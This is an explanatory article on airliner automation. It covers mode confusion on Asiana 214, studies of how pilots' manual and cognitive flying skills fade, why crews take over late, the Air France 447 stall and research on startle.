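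Another remedy is to make mode changes more conspicuous. The green box around "HOLD" shows that a visual cue may not be enough when both pilots are busy. A chime for every change would not work well either, because pilots would soon learn to ignore it. The NTSB's account of Asiana 214 includes seven changes of autopilot or autothrottle mode in the last six minutes, most of them harmless. It makes more sense to alert pilots to a dangerous result, such as low speed. The 777 had a low-speed alert, but its designers intended it for cruise, and it sounded only 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB suggested that an alert for the approach should take account of speed, height and the time the engines need to produce thrust.

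Airlines can introduce the third remedy, calling out mode changes, without altering the aircraft. The pilot who selects a mode announces it, and the other pilot checks the display. At San Francisco, a call of "flight level change" might have led the instructor to notice the 3,000-foot setting. The NTSB considered the missing call the likely reason he did not notice the mode. But callouts work best for changes a pilot makes deliberately, because when the system changes mode by itself, a pilot has to notice the change before announcing it.

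Training can help with changes of this kind if pilots practise them in realistic situations. Sarter and Woods recommended continuing this training after pilots qualify, because many of the gaps appear only in events that are rare on ordinary flights.

### Why the problem lasted

In September 2013, two months after the crash, a joint government and industry group that included Sarter and Woods published the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*. The group acknowledged major improvements in design, training and operation since 1996, when the FAA had reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation. But the problems it analysed still included mode selection errors and inadequate understanding of the automation.

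This is probably partly because airliners stay in service for decades. Airlines had been using the 777's autothrottle for 18 years by the time of the NTSB's hearing on the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). Improving the design of new aircraft doesn't help pilots who fly older ones, and pilots who move between types, as Asiana's captain did, can bring expectations from one to another.

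These gaps are also hard to find. A pilot can misunderstand a mode for years because familiar methods work on nearly every flight, so neither the pilot nor the airline has a reason to correct the mistake. Surveys understate the problem because pilots cannot report gaps they do not know about.

Meanwhile, pilots had more reason to use the automation's modes. AeroSafety World (2008) describes an international effort to replace older approaches with ones that made full use of an aircraft's automatic guidance. These approaches can reduce improvised descents like the one that went wrong at San Francisco, but crews must understand the modes that fly them. In an article that cites work from 2024, Barshi writes that the industry still struggles with the pilot's role as supervisor of automation.

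## What happens to flying skills that go unused

A pilot who cannot work out what a mode is doing can switch the automation off and fly by hand. That solves the problem only if the pilot can still do the work the automation was doing, and airline pilots get little practice at it.

Flying takes both hand-eye and cognitive skill. Pilots use hand-eye skill to scan the instruments and move the controls to correct what they show. Keeping a needle centred during an approach is mostly this kind of work. They use cognitive skill to keep track of where the aircraft is, what to do next, and whether an instrument is wrong. For example, they may have to remember that the descent to 3,000 feet starts at the next radio beacon.

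### Four months without flying

In the classic experiment on unused flying skills, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient at instrument flying, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), hand-eye skills that the pilots had learned well were surprisingly resistant to forgetting. But the pilots had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations.

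Casner and colleagues see the same pattern in US rules. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years can still legally make a private flight in good visibility without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

Research outside aviation supports this. In 1998, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues reviewed studies of skill decay. According to Ebbatson's *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), they found that mainly mental tasks performed without feedback fade faster than physical tasks with continuous feedback. This makes sense in a cockpit. A rusty pilot who lets a wing drop sees it on the display at once and levels the wing. But if the pilot forgets to start a descent, the aircraft keeps flying smoothly and the needles may all stay still.

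The two kinds of skill overlap, however. When Ebbatson asked expert pilots how they fly a large jet by hand, they described predicting what it would do next and simplifying the job with rules of thumb. Jet engines respond slowly, so a pilot who waits for the speed to fall before adding thrust is already late. Controlling speed therefore takes some thinking ahead as well as manual skill, and pilots were weak at it in several of the later experiments.

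### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

Airline pilots fly regularly, without four-month breaks, but the automation does most of the work while they watch. Casner and colleagues studied whether watching maintains their flying skills. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, who volunteered and were paid by the hour. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year.

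In a NASA simulator, each pilot flew near Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A second 747 pilot, working with the experimenters, carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

For the hand-eye test, the aircraft followed a route stored in the FMS, and the pilots flew it in three ways:

- with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all on
- by hand, following the flight director, with the autothrottle on
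- by hand on raw data, without the flight director and with the pilot setting the thrust

The pilots flew the fully automatic version only on the arrival. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing the course or descent path reached the edge of its scale.

| Target | Autopilot | By hand, flight director | By hand, raw data |
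|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: runway centreline | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: descent path | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | Not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
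| Abandoned landing: course | Not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Abandoned landing: speed | Not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Abandoned landing: altitude | Not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Added up, the pilots missed 19 of 336 targets with the flight director (6 percent) and 34 of 336 on raw data (10 percent). Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were largely intact, with some rust. For course and altitude that seems fair. It is generous for speed after an abandoned landing, where pilots on raw data missed more than a third of their targets. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two ways of flying by hand. (The paper's text has it the wrong way round, but its table is clear.)

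On the arrival, pilots missed more speed targets with the flight director and autothrottle than on raw data, but the raw-data misses were much larger, averaging 42 knots against 15. The difference in the number of misses could be due to chance, though Casner and colleagues suspected a problem with the autothrottle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when it is used without the autopilot.

### Navigating without the computer

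For the first cognitive test, the pilots had to navigate without the FMS, using a chart and VOR beacons, which are ground stations that give an aircraft its bearing. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it, even occasionally.

All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one flew to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They went wrong afterwards:

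- Four pilots did not begin a descent that they had just read off the chart and said aloud. They missed five altitude targets by an average of nearly 4,700 feet.
- The final approach course printed on the chart went unset in four cases. Those four pilots passed two miles or more to one side of the point where a crew that cannot see the runway must abandon the landing.
- Another three announced that point at least three miles too early or too late.
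- Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the whole task without an error. The others could fly the aircraft, but they did not keep checking the chart for where they were and what came next, which the flight management system (FMS) normally tracks for them.

### Diagnosing a failed instrument

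The researchers then disabled the system that warns pilots of faults and introduced three failures. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. All five who did not check strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did. The second failure was a false heading. Fifteen pilots noticed it, ten cross-checked, and only nine worked out the cause. This makes it the hardest of the three to diagnose, although Werfelman (2015) reported in *Use It or Lose It* that it was the easiest.

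In the third failure, a blockage caused the same error in every airspeed indicator in the cockpit. Fifteen pilots followed the false speed until they set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they sorted the problem out, and the other half had between four and 13.

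Fifteen of the 16 pilots eventually diagnosed the airspeed failure, so a lack of understanding cannot fully explain their difficulties. Many knew or suspected what was wrong but still had trouble flying the aircraft safely while they dealt with it. Seven pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

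### What 16 volunteers and a correlation can show

When 15 of 16 experienced pilots make an operationally significant error on a task they once mastered, the error is not a rare personal failing, but a sample of 16 is too small to show how common it is. Half of the pilots had four or more stall warnings, but the true share among similar pilots could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Volunteers may also differ from other pilots, perhaps by being more confident. On a real flight, the second pilot would catch some of the errors.

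Casner and colleagues also recorded mind wandering, using the same two-minute prompts as Casner and Schooler. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Squaring the correlation shows that about 30 percent of the variation in these pilots' error counts was associated with differences in mind wandering, which does not mean that mind wandering caused 30 percent of the errors. With 16 pilots, the estimate is very imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The correlation between mind wandering and the number of stall warnings was 0.76, with an interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.91.

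The study's explanation is that pilots who follow along in their heads while the FMS navigates are rehearsing the skill, and pilots who think about something else are letting it fade. That may be right, but the wandering thoughts were measured in the same sessions as the errors, not over the preceding months. A pilot who slept badly might lose focus and make mistakes that day without having lost any skill. Closer attention to the FMS would preserve skill only if the first explanation is correct. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to assign pilots at random to a period of active monitoring and test them before and after.

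A larger problem with comparing the two kinds of skill is that the pilots had not left both unused to the same degree. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep in practice. Two flew on raw data for practice, and none navigated by beacons alone. All of them presumably also handled the controls on some take-offs and landings. Their manual skills may therefore have held up better simply because they used them more. Mengelkoch and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants stop flying entirely, and they found the same difference, so the two experiments together are more convincing than the newer one alone.

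### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson asked which pilots keep their handling skill. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline in a full simulator, straight after their annual licence check. The pilots had to fly an instrument approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, then abandon the approach because the cloud was lower than reported.

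An examiner judged 22 percent of the performances tolerable but weak, although all the pilots had just passed the licence check. Ebbatson also recorded how far the aircraft strayed from its path and how much the pilot moved the controls, since a skilled pilot can hold the same path with smaller movements. He then compared these measures with the pilots' experience.

Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure. Pilots with more hours in older, less automated aircraft made slightly calmer control movements, mainly in the climb after the abandoned landing, but they did not fly more accurately. The best predictor was the number of approaches the pilot had flown by hand in the previous month. Pilots who had flown more of these held a steadier speed on the approach, with a correlation of −0.44 between practice and variation in speed.

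Ebbatson tested 74 measures of performance, so about four should have come out significant by luck alone. He found barely more than that for long-term experience, with six, but 12 for recent practice. The speed result is among the strongest of those 12, so it is hard to dismiss as luck. Still, nobody told these pilots how much to fly by hand, and good pilots may do it more often because they enjoy it more. The pilots had flown between zero and ten manual approaches in the month, and Ebbatson thinks their attitudes may partly explain the difference.

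*Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills* (Young, Fanjoy and Suckow, 2006), an earlier study, gives some support. An instructor rated 110 professional pilots preparing for airline interviews in a training device with old-fashioned round dials. Pilots who flew more approaches by hand controlled the aircraft more smoothly, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in smoothness. The abstract also links the use of automation to a poorer instrument scan, but the results section reports no significant relationship between the two. Pilots with more hours in computerised cockpits knew instrument procedures better.

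### Lower marks

Gillen (2010) reported more worrying results in *Diminishing Skills?*, published by the Flight Safety Foundation. Thirty US airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data during their regular simulator training, with no briefing, autothrottle or map. A check pilot graded their flying from 1 to 5. A 4 meant the pilot had met the standard for an airline transport licence, a 3 meant minor deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant major deviations lasting more than ten seconds.

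The pilots' average mark was below 4 on every manoeuvre. It was highest, at 3.2, for take-off and lowest, at less than 2.4, for holding, in which the aircraft flies a racetrack pattern while it waits. These marks did not match the pilots' opinions of their own skill. All 30 had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and an abandoned landing on raw data alone.

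The pilots whom Young and colleagues tested judged themselves much more accurately, but only after the flight. Pilots can apparently judge an hour of flying they have just done more accurately than a skill they have not used for years. That is a problem for any airline that lets pilots decide how much practice they need. Most pilots do sense some decline. In Gillen's survey, 79 percent agreed that their basic instrument skills had got worse, and 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots thought the same about their manual flying.

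Neither Gillen nor Casner and colleagues had tested their pilots years earlier, so they could only infer a loss of skill from present performance. Veillette's 1995 study, which Ebbatson describes, came closer to isolating the effect of automation. It compared pilots of two versions of the same jet, one with traditional instruments and little automation and the other with electronic displays and a lot of automation. In a simulator, the pilots of the more automated version followed courses and approaches significantly less accurately.

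But Veillette did not record each pilot's flying history, and the two groups may have differed in more than the aircraft they flew. His measure, root-mean-square error, was also crude. It gives the same score to a pilot who flies steadily 10 knots too fast and to one who swings between 10 knots fast and 10 knots slow, though only the second is struggling for control.

### Why the studies disagree

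Much of the gap between "largely intact" and "below standard" comes from the scoring. A pilot who drifts 150 feet off altitude and corrects it has made no error under Casner and colleagues' rules, but Gillen's check pilot could well give the same flying a 3, which is below standard. So the two groups of pilots could have flown almost equally well.

The tasks also differed. Gillen's pilots did best on the take-off, which is mostly hand-eye work that pilots do all the time. They did worst on the hold, where a pilot without a map has to work out how to enter the pattern, time each leg and allow for the wind. This fits the finding that cognitive skill declines more than hand-eye skill, but it fits just as well with the fact that pilots almost never fly a hold on raw data. Ebbatson's task included a failed engine, which made it difficult enough to expose weaknesses that a routine approach would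 hide.

The type of aircraft a pilot flies has a less clear effect on skill loss than one would expect. Ebbatson predicted that long-haul pilots would lose more skill because they make far fewer landings. Gillen compared 12 pilots of wide-body (long-haul) aircraft with 18 of narrow-body aircraft and found no significant difference. The wide-body pilots had more experience in older aircraft but did not perform visibly better. Gillen thinks this is because narrow-body pilots take off, land and manoeuvre far more often, which improves their skills. With groups this small, he could also have missed a real difference.

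Career history probably explains some of the rest. Casner's pilots had about three times as many hours as Ebbatson's, and all had learned to fly on raw data. Total hours predicted accuracy in the study by Young and colleagues but not in Ebbatson's. This may be because Young's group mixed airline, corporate and military pilots, while Ebbatson's pilots all worked for one airline and had passed the same check the same day.

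More recent publications have not settled the matter. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reviews the research and proposes a training programme, without a new experiment. He models forgetting as exponential decay:

skill after time t = starting skill × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets it at 0.089 per month, based on a loss of about 30 percent of cognitive skill in four months. At that rate, skill would fall to 80 percent, his minimum, after two and a half months. He attributes that loss figure to Casner and colleagues, but they do not report it. They did not test anyone before and after a gap, and the four months come from the 1971 experiment. The curve has a reasonable general shape, but nobody should use it to set a training interval.

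### A practice budget

A rough estimate of how much hand-flying practice a pilot gets in a year requires the number of flights, the share on which that pilot is the pilot flying, and the minutes flown by hand on each of those.

Ebbatson's short-haul pilots averaged 25 flights in the month before the test, and he puts the figure for long-haul pilots at six or eight. The two pilots on a short flight can take turns flying. Long-haul flights often carry a third pilot, so a fair guess is that each pilot flies one flight in three. An Associated Press report, which a pilot posted in the forum thread *More serious concerns about loss of flying skills among airline pilots*, gives about three minutes of hand flying per flight.

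| | Short-haul pilot | Long-haul pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a month | 25 | 7 |
| Flights a year | 300 | 84 |
| Share as pilot flying | One half | One third |
| Flights a year as pilot flying | 150 | 28 |
| Minutes by hand on each | 3 | 3 |
| Time by hand in a year | 7.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The figure of three minutes per flight is the least reliable number here. FAA officials' estimate that 90 percent of flying is automatic implies twelve minutes of hand flying on a two-hour trip. At twelve minutes per flight, the totals rise to 30 hours for the short-haul pilot and 5.6 hours for the long-haul pilot. With either figure, the long-haul pilot gets about a fifth as much practice as the short-haul pilot, and both get it in short bursts near the runway.

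Pilots can change these totals a lot if their airline lets them. Suppose that disconnecting the autopilot early adds four minutes of hand-flying to an approach. At three such approaches a month, the average in Ebbatson's group, a short-haul pilot gains 2.4 hours a year. At ten a month, the gain is eight hours, which more than doubles the lower total. Ebbatson notes that one prominent low-cost carrier in Europe encouraged routine manual flight, while another preferred pilots to use the automation.

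Pilots practice only part of the skill during most of this time. With the flight director on, they do not have to work out what the aircraft is doing from the separate instruments, and Casner and colleagues doubt that such flying keeps the instrument scan sharp. Their 16 pilots had no practice time for navigating without the FMS.

Pilots can practice cognitive skills without switching off any automation. For example, they can work out where the descent should begin before looking at the computer's answer. A pilot who flies 150 times a year could do this on every flight, taking perhaps half a minute each time. Casner and colleagues also suggest practicing on desktop simulators, which cost far less than full simulators.

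No experiment has shown how many hours of practice pilots need to stay safe. Ebbatson found that pilots with more recent practice tended to fly more steadily, but did not identify a level below which they become unsafe.

### Pilots who never built the skill

The finding that hand-eye skill lasts is reassuring, but it comes from pilots who had first learned that skill thoroughly. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may no longer hold if airlines and flight schools reduce basic handling or instrument scanning in initial training.

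A review of research on skill retention by MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, describes two laboratory experiments with ordinary students that suggest how much initial training matters. In one, 465 students practised keeping a moving target centred for either one hour or eight. Two years later, the eight-hour group had lost its entire advantage. Pilots train for far longer than eight hours, but the result shows that the benefit of a moderate amount of extra practice at the start does not last indefinitely. In the other experiment, with 538 students, those who had trained more needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their former level, so early training can help later even when the skill has visibly faded.

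A rusty veteran therefore needs a refresher, while a pilot who never mastered raw-data flying needs the original course, and a few extra approaches on passenger flights are a poor substitute for it. Ebbatson also describes how pilots with little experience of manual flight can lack the confidence to switch the automation off, and so never gain that experience. Pilots who moved to the first highly automated airliners in the 1980s had years of hand-flying behind them, and in one survey from 1985, 87 percent said they tried to fly by hand as much as possible. By 2009 many pilots were starting their careers on small airliners that were highly automated.

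Ebbatson's results do not contradict this worry, even though years in older aircraft gave his pilots little protection. All of them held airline licences and had just shown an examiner that they could fly by hand, so he compared only pilots who already had a foundation, some more than others. Leonidov cites research in which pilots who had flown light aircraft extensively by hand often had stronger basic skills when they moved to automated cockpits, which suggests that the foundation matters.

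Weak handling skills would also make the cognitive problems worse. An expert moves the controls with little conscious thought, which leaves attention for the chart and the clock. A pilot who has to think about each correction has less attention for working out the next step or spotting a false reading. The 16 pilots in the 747 simulator got lost even though most of them could fly the aircraft accurately without much effort. A pilot who found flying hard would probably have done worse at both flying and navigating.

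## Why pilots take over late or not at all

Pilots who can still fly well by hand sometimes leave the automation in control after it has begun to go wrong, or take over when too little height or speed remains. Taking over looks like a single act, pressing a button, but the pilot has to get through five steps:

1. Notice that the aircraft is not doing what it should.
2. Doubt the automation, rather than an instrument or one's own memory of the plan.
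3. Decide to intervene instead of waiting to see whether the automation recovers.
4. Disconnect it, or move to a simpler mode.
5. Fly the aircraft from whatever state it is in.

Pilots have little time for any of this near the ground. An aircraft at 500 feet that is descending at 1,200 feet per minute, as Asiana 214 was, will reach the ground in 25 seconds. Spending five seconds on each step would use all of that time. The crew of Air France 447 also failed to recover, although they started from 35,000 feet and had more than four minutes.

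### What the 2013 working group counted

The broadest study of where these steps go wrong came from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint government and industry body, in September 2013. The group read the official reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, and 734 confidential reports that US pilots and controllers filed between 2001 and 2007. It coded every report on the same form, with categories for errors, threats and automation problems. It also used Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) data from 9,155 ordinary flights and interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

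| Factor in the accident reports | Share | Approximate number out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual handling or flight control error | Over 60% | 16 or more |
| Crew coordination problem | Over 60% | 16 or more |
| Pilots out of the control loop | Over 50% | 14 or more |
| Mode selection error | 27% | 7 |
| Pilots overconfident in the automation | About 25% | 6 or 7 |

One accident can appear in several rows. "Out of the control loop" meant that the pilots had come to play only a minor part in operating the aircraft and were not ready to take control.

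The category in the first row was much wider than lost manual flying skill, and included wrong flap and thrust settings and missed taxiways. In the accidents and major incidents, the errors included mismanaging the autothrottle, letting the speed decay, and failing to take control after the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected, in some cases because nobody had noticed the disconnection. Several of these errors were failures of the earlier steps.

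Like the NTSB's figure on monitoring failures, these percentages are shares of selected accidents, in this case ones that involved the systems the group was studying, and do not measure risk per flight. In the group's own figures, equipment malfunctions were a factor in 15 percent of the accidents, but LOSA observers recorded them as a threat on 20 percent of normal flights. Accident investigators list a malfunction when they think it contributed, whereas LOSA observers record any that the crew had to deal with. Treating the two figures as comparable would lead to the absurd conclusion that a flight with a malfunction is about 30 percent less likely to crash than a flight without one. Estimating the danger of a factor requires counting it the same way on flights that crashed and flights that didn't.

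### What pilots put right

A fifth of normal flights have a malfunction, and almost all of those flights land safely, partly because the crew deals with it. The working group's first finding was that pilots routinely reduce risk and that the aviation system depends on their doing so. Only one flight in ten goes as the crew first programmed it into the FMS. On the rest, pilots adapt to new clearances, weather, congestion or faults. They also catch mistakes by controllers, mechanics and each other, and check stored data that may be wrong, such as the holding patterns in the FMS database.

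Sometimes no checklist covers the problem. In August 2005, the computers of a Malaysia Airlines 777 near Perth used data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, which upset the aircraft's flight path. The manuals had no specific instructions for such an event. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at low height on the approach to Heathrow. The crew kept control, and the aircraft hit the ground with its wings level.

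Investigators seldom record successes like these unless the event was serious enough to investigate. The group worried that rule-makers who saw only the errors might change the system in ways that made it harder for pilots to intervene well.

### Reasons to wait

Pilots can notice a deviation only if they were expecting something else. The working group analysed more than 2,200 narratives by LOSA observers about crews who used automation especially well or badly. Crews who announced and cross-checked each mode were still sometimes confused. Those who avoided confusion had worked out what the automation would do next and had briefed each other in more detail than their procedures required.

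Trust delays the second step. According to the same narratives, skipping a cross-check rarely affected the flight path, because the data were nearly always right. Pilots under time pressure therefore learn that checking has little benefit. One operator called the result a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious.

Intervening can also seem like the worse option, as the LOSA figures show for unstabilised approaches, in which the speed, path or configuration is outside the airline's limits. Of every 1,000 such approaches, about 870 ended in a normal landing and another 100 in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Only 30 ended in a go-around, which the rules generally require, and in about 29 of those the crew then exceeded some other limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. Experience therefore teaches pilots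 to continue, because continuing nearly always ends well and going around nearly always leaves them with something to explain. The figures do not prove that continuing was safer, since a go-around with the flaps out slightly too fast is much less serious than a crash.

Low confidence and company policy both delay pilots in disconnecting the autopilot. Some pilots told the group that they doubted their manual skills, had few chances to practise, and felt more comfortable leaving a difficult situation to the automation. Some operators had policies favouring automation over manual flying, and monitored pilots' compliance. A pilot at such an airline who disconnects the autopilot and then strays from the cleared path has broken both the policy and the clearance. The group thought such policies could erode manual skill and make pilots rely more on automation. It based this mostly on interviews,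 and few of the people who described declining skills could offer direct evidence. SKYbrary's *Startle Reflex* recommends enough manual practice for pilots to stay confident that they can handle a sudden emergency. Confidence alone is not enough, though, since the pilots in Gillen's study rated their raw-data flying well above the marks they got.

Two pilots can also each wait for the other to act, as happened on Air France 447. The pilot monitoring may assume that the pilot flying has seen the problem and is correcting it. Taking the controls from a colleague is also a bigger step than switching off the automation.

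### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, it was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet, at the edge of a cloud layer, with the autopilot and autothrust on. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. A 32-year-old copilot in the right seat was the pilot flying, and a 37-year-old copilot with more than twice his flying hours was monitoring from the left.

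The *Final Report* (2012) of BEA, the French accident investigation agency, begins the sequence of events with ice crystals that blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft calculates its airspeed from this pressure. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law, which has no hard limit to prevent a stall.

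| Seconds after autopilot disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pilot flying says he has the controls; he soon pulls the nose up |
| 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | Pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 | Left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 | Stall warning starts again and keeps sounding; pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 60 | All three airspeeds agree, at 185 knots |
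| 92 | Pilot monitoring takes control; pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | Captain returns |
| 100 | Stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| About 130 | Pilot flying pushes the nose down; stall warning returns |
| 252 | Ground-proximity warning sounds |
| 263 | Recording ends |

The autopilot disconnected by itself, so the takeover was not late. The pilot flying went straight to the last step, flying the aircraft, without going through the earlier ones, and did not know what was wrong. He tried to level the wings by moving the sidestick from side to side, almost to its stops, and within about ten seconds had raised the nose to 11 degrees.

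At that height an aircraft has very little spare thrust, so it can climb fast only by giving up speed. If thrust exactly balances drag, the exchange is:

new speed² = old speed² − 2 × g × height gained

An aircraft that climbs 3,000 feet (914 metres) in this way slows from 240 metres per second to about 200. Air France 447 climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and lost more speed than the formula gives because its thrust was too low for level flight. As the aircraft slowed, its wing needed an ever greater angle of attack to produce the same lift, and eventually stalled.

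The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about 6 degrees. The pilot monitoring then went back to working out what had failed and tried to call the captain, so BEA thinks he probably took the lower nose as a sign that the problem was under control. The stall warning started again within seconds. The pilot monitoring took control 46 seconds later and made two inputs to the left, but none to lower the nose. Neither pilot announced that he was taking priority over the other's sidestick.

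The two copilots' roles were unclear. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced one his relief, but after the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced one took the lead without either of them saying so. Air France's training did not systematically prepare copilots to act as relief captain.

### What the copilots had not practised

Both copilots had practised stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the A320. They practised at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming and how to respond. At 35,000 feet, the normal angle of attack is very close to the one that triggers the warning. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet when he learned to fly the A300, but the aircraft was already falling when he reached the cockpit.

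All three had also done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous year or so. The exercise was set at low altitude, where the main danger is hitting the ground, and did not include the many messages that appeared on the A330's central alert screen that night. According to the BEA, these differences may explain why neither copilot called for the procedure they had practised.

They had had little practice of any other kind. The pilot flying had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days but had made only one landing and two take-offs. The pilot monitoring had flown the outbound leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification current, since he had not landed an A330 for almost three months.

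### Lost skill, startle or design

SKYbrary attributes the pilot flying's large nose-up input to the startle reflex. The BEA agrees that startle helps explain the first input, along with turbulence, a displayed altitude loss of about 300 feet, and his lack of practice in handling an aircraft at high altitude. But it finds his continued nose-up inputs much harder to understand and offers only possible reasons, such as mental overload and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

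"Lost skill" also fits poorly because neither copilot's training record shows that he ever learned how an airliner handles near its ceiling in alternate law. BEA thought a better understanding of the trade-off between height and speed, which Air France's manuals covered, could have helped the copilots see that they had to descend.

The displays made the problem harder to recognise. They showed no message that the airspeeds were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast, and about 50 seconds after the second stall warning began, the pilot flying said he had the impression they had too much speed. The flight director was also misleading. Its bars vanished, then came back in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow them. The bars may well explain why he kept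 pulling up, but not why he began, since they had disappeared around that time.

The stall warning had two weaknesses. Another alarm, for departing from the assigned altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous, so the crew may not have taken in another sound. Later, deep in the stall, the warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the data became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm. This would have confused anyone, including the captain, but it began 100 seconds in, when the aircraft was already out of control.

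On an aircraft with linked columns instead of separate sidesticks, the pilot monitoring would have felt his colleague pull the column back, and might have taken over sooner. But he had already worked out from his instruments that they were climbing, and had said so. He had no reason to think that telling his colleague to descend would not be enough.

BEA studied earlier events in which airliners lost their speed indications in cruise. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and none applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those crews did not crash, so these mistakes alone cannot explain why this flight did. The difference was the sustained nose-up input. Startle and inexperience at high altitude probably started it, and misleading displays and poor coordination probably let it continue.

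### Startle in the simulator

Startle is a physical and emotional response to something sudden and threatening, and it begins with a reflex within about a tenth of a second. Surprise is the mental reaction to an event that does not fit what a person expected. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* says that pilots' reactions can range from freezing to overreacting at the controls.

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew a simulated light twin-engine plane alone through eight scenarios, including an engine failure, a lightning strike, a false stall warning and two uneventful flights. During each event, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it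 was odd and twice if it was even. Afterwards, they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, from 1 to 5.

Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale, after allowing for differences between pilots and between scenarios. Surprise had no measurable effect of its own, and neither reaction affected accuracy. Moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would therefore slow each response by about a fifth of a second. The engine failure had a larger effect, slowing responses by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, in addition to the effect of startle. The lightning strike was the most startling event, but pilots responded about as quickly during it as on a normal take-off. Startle apparently matters much more when the pilot also has to fly the aircraft out of trouble.

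The pilots rated their own startle after each flight, so some may have rated it higher because they knew they had struggled. The experiment measured spare attention rather than how quickly pilots take over from an autopilot, and each pilot flew a light twin alone, with nobody to share the work. Laboratory results from 2025 conflict. Chen and colleagues report that Duchevet and colleagues found the same pattern as they did, whereas Schwartz and colleagues found no impairment after startle and a slight improvement on demanding tasks. They suggest that people recover quickly in a laboratory because nothing there threatens them.

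Startle can also result from taking over late. The research project MAN4GEN tested airline pilots' monitoring of a highly reliable flight control system. A member of the project told the Flight Safety Foundation that a slow deviation can startle the crew if they react to it too late. If so, better monitoring would prevent some startle.

Cristian Mandu, an Airbus examiner and captain, argued at a 2026 conference that startled pilots recover fastest when they have a "memory item", a short drill practised until it is automatic. Halldale's *The Missing Pillar* reports his proposal for a universal drill that pilots could use in any emergency. He based the argument on his own observations and a much simplified model of the brain, not on a controlled trial. With drills for specific faults, a pilot has to recognise the fault before starting the right drill. On Air France 447, the airspeed procedure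 had memory items, but neither copilot connected the missing speeds with the procedure.

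## How automatic flight became the norm despite early warnings

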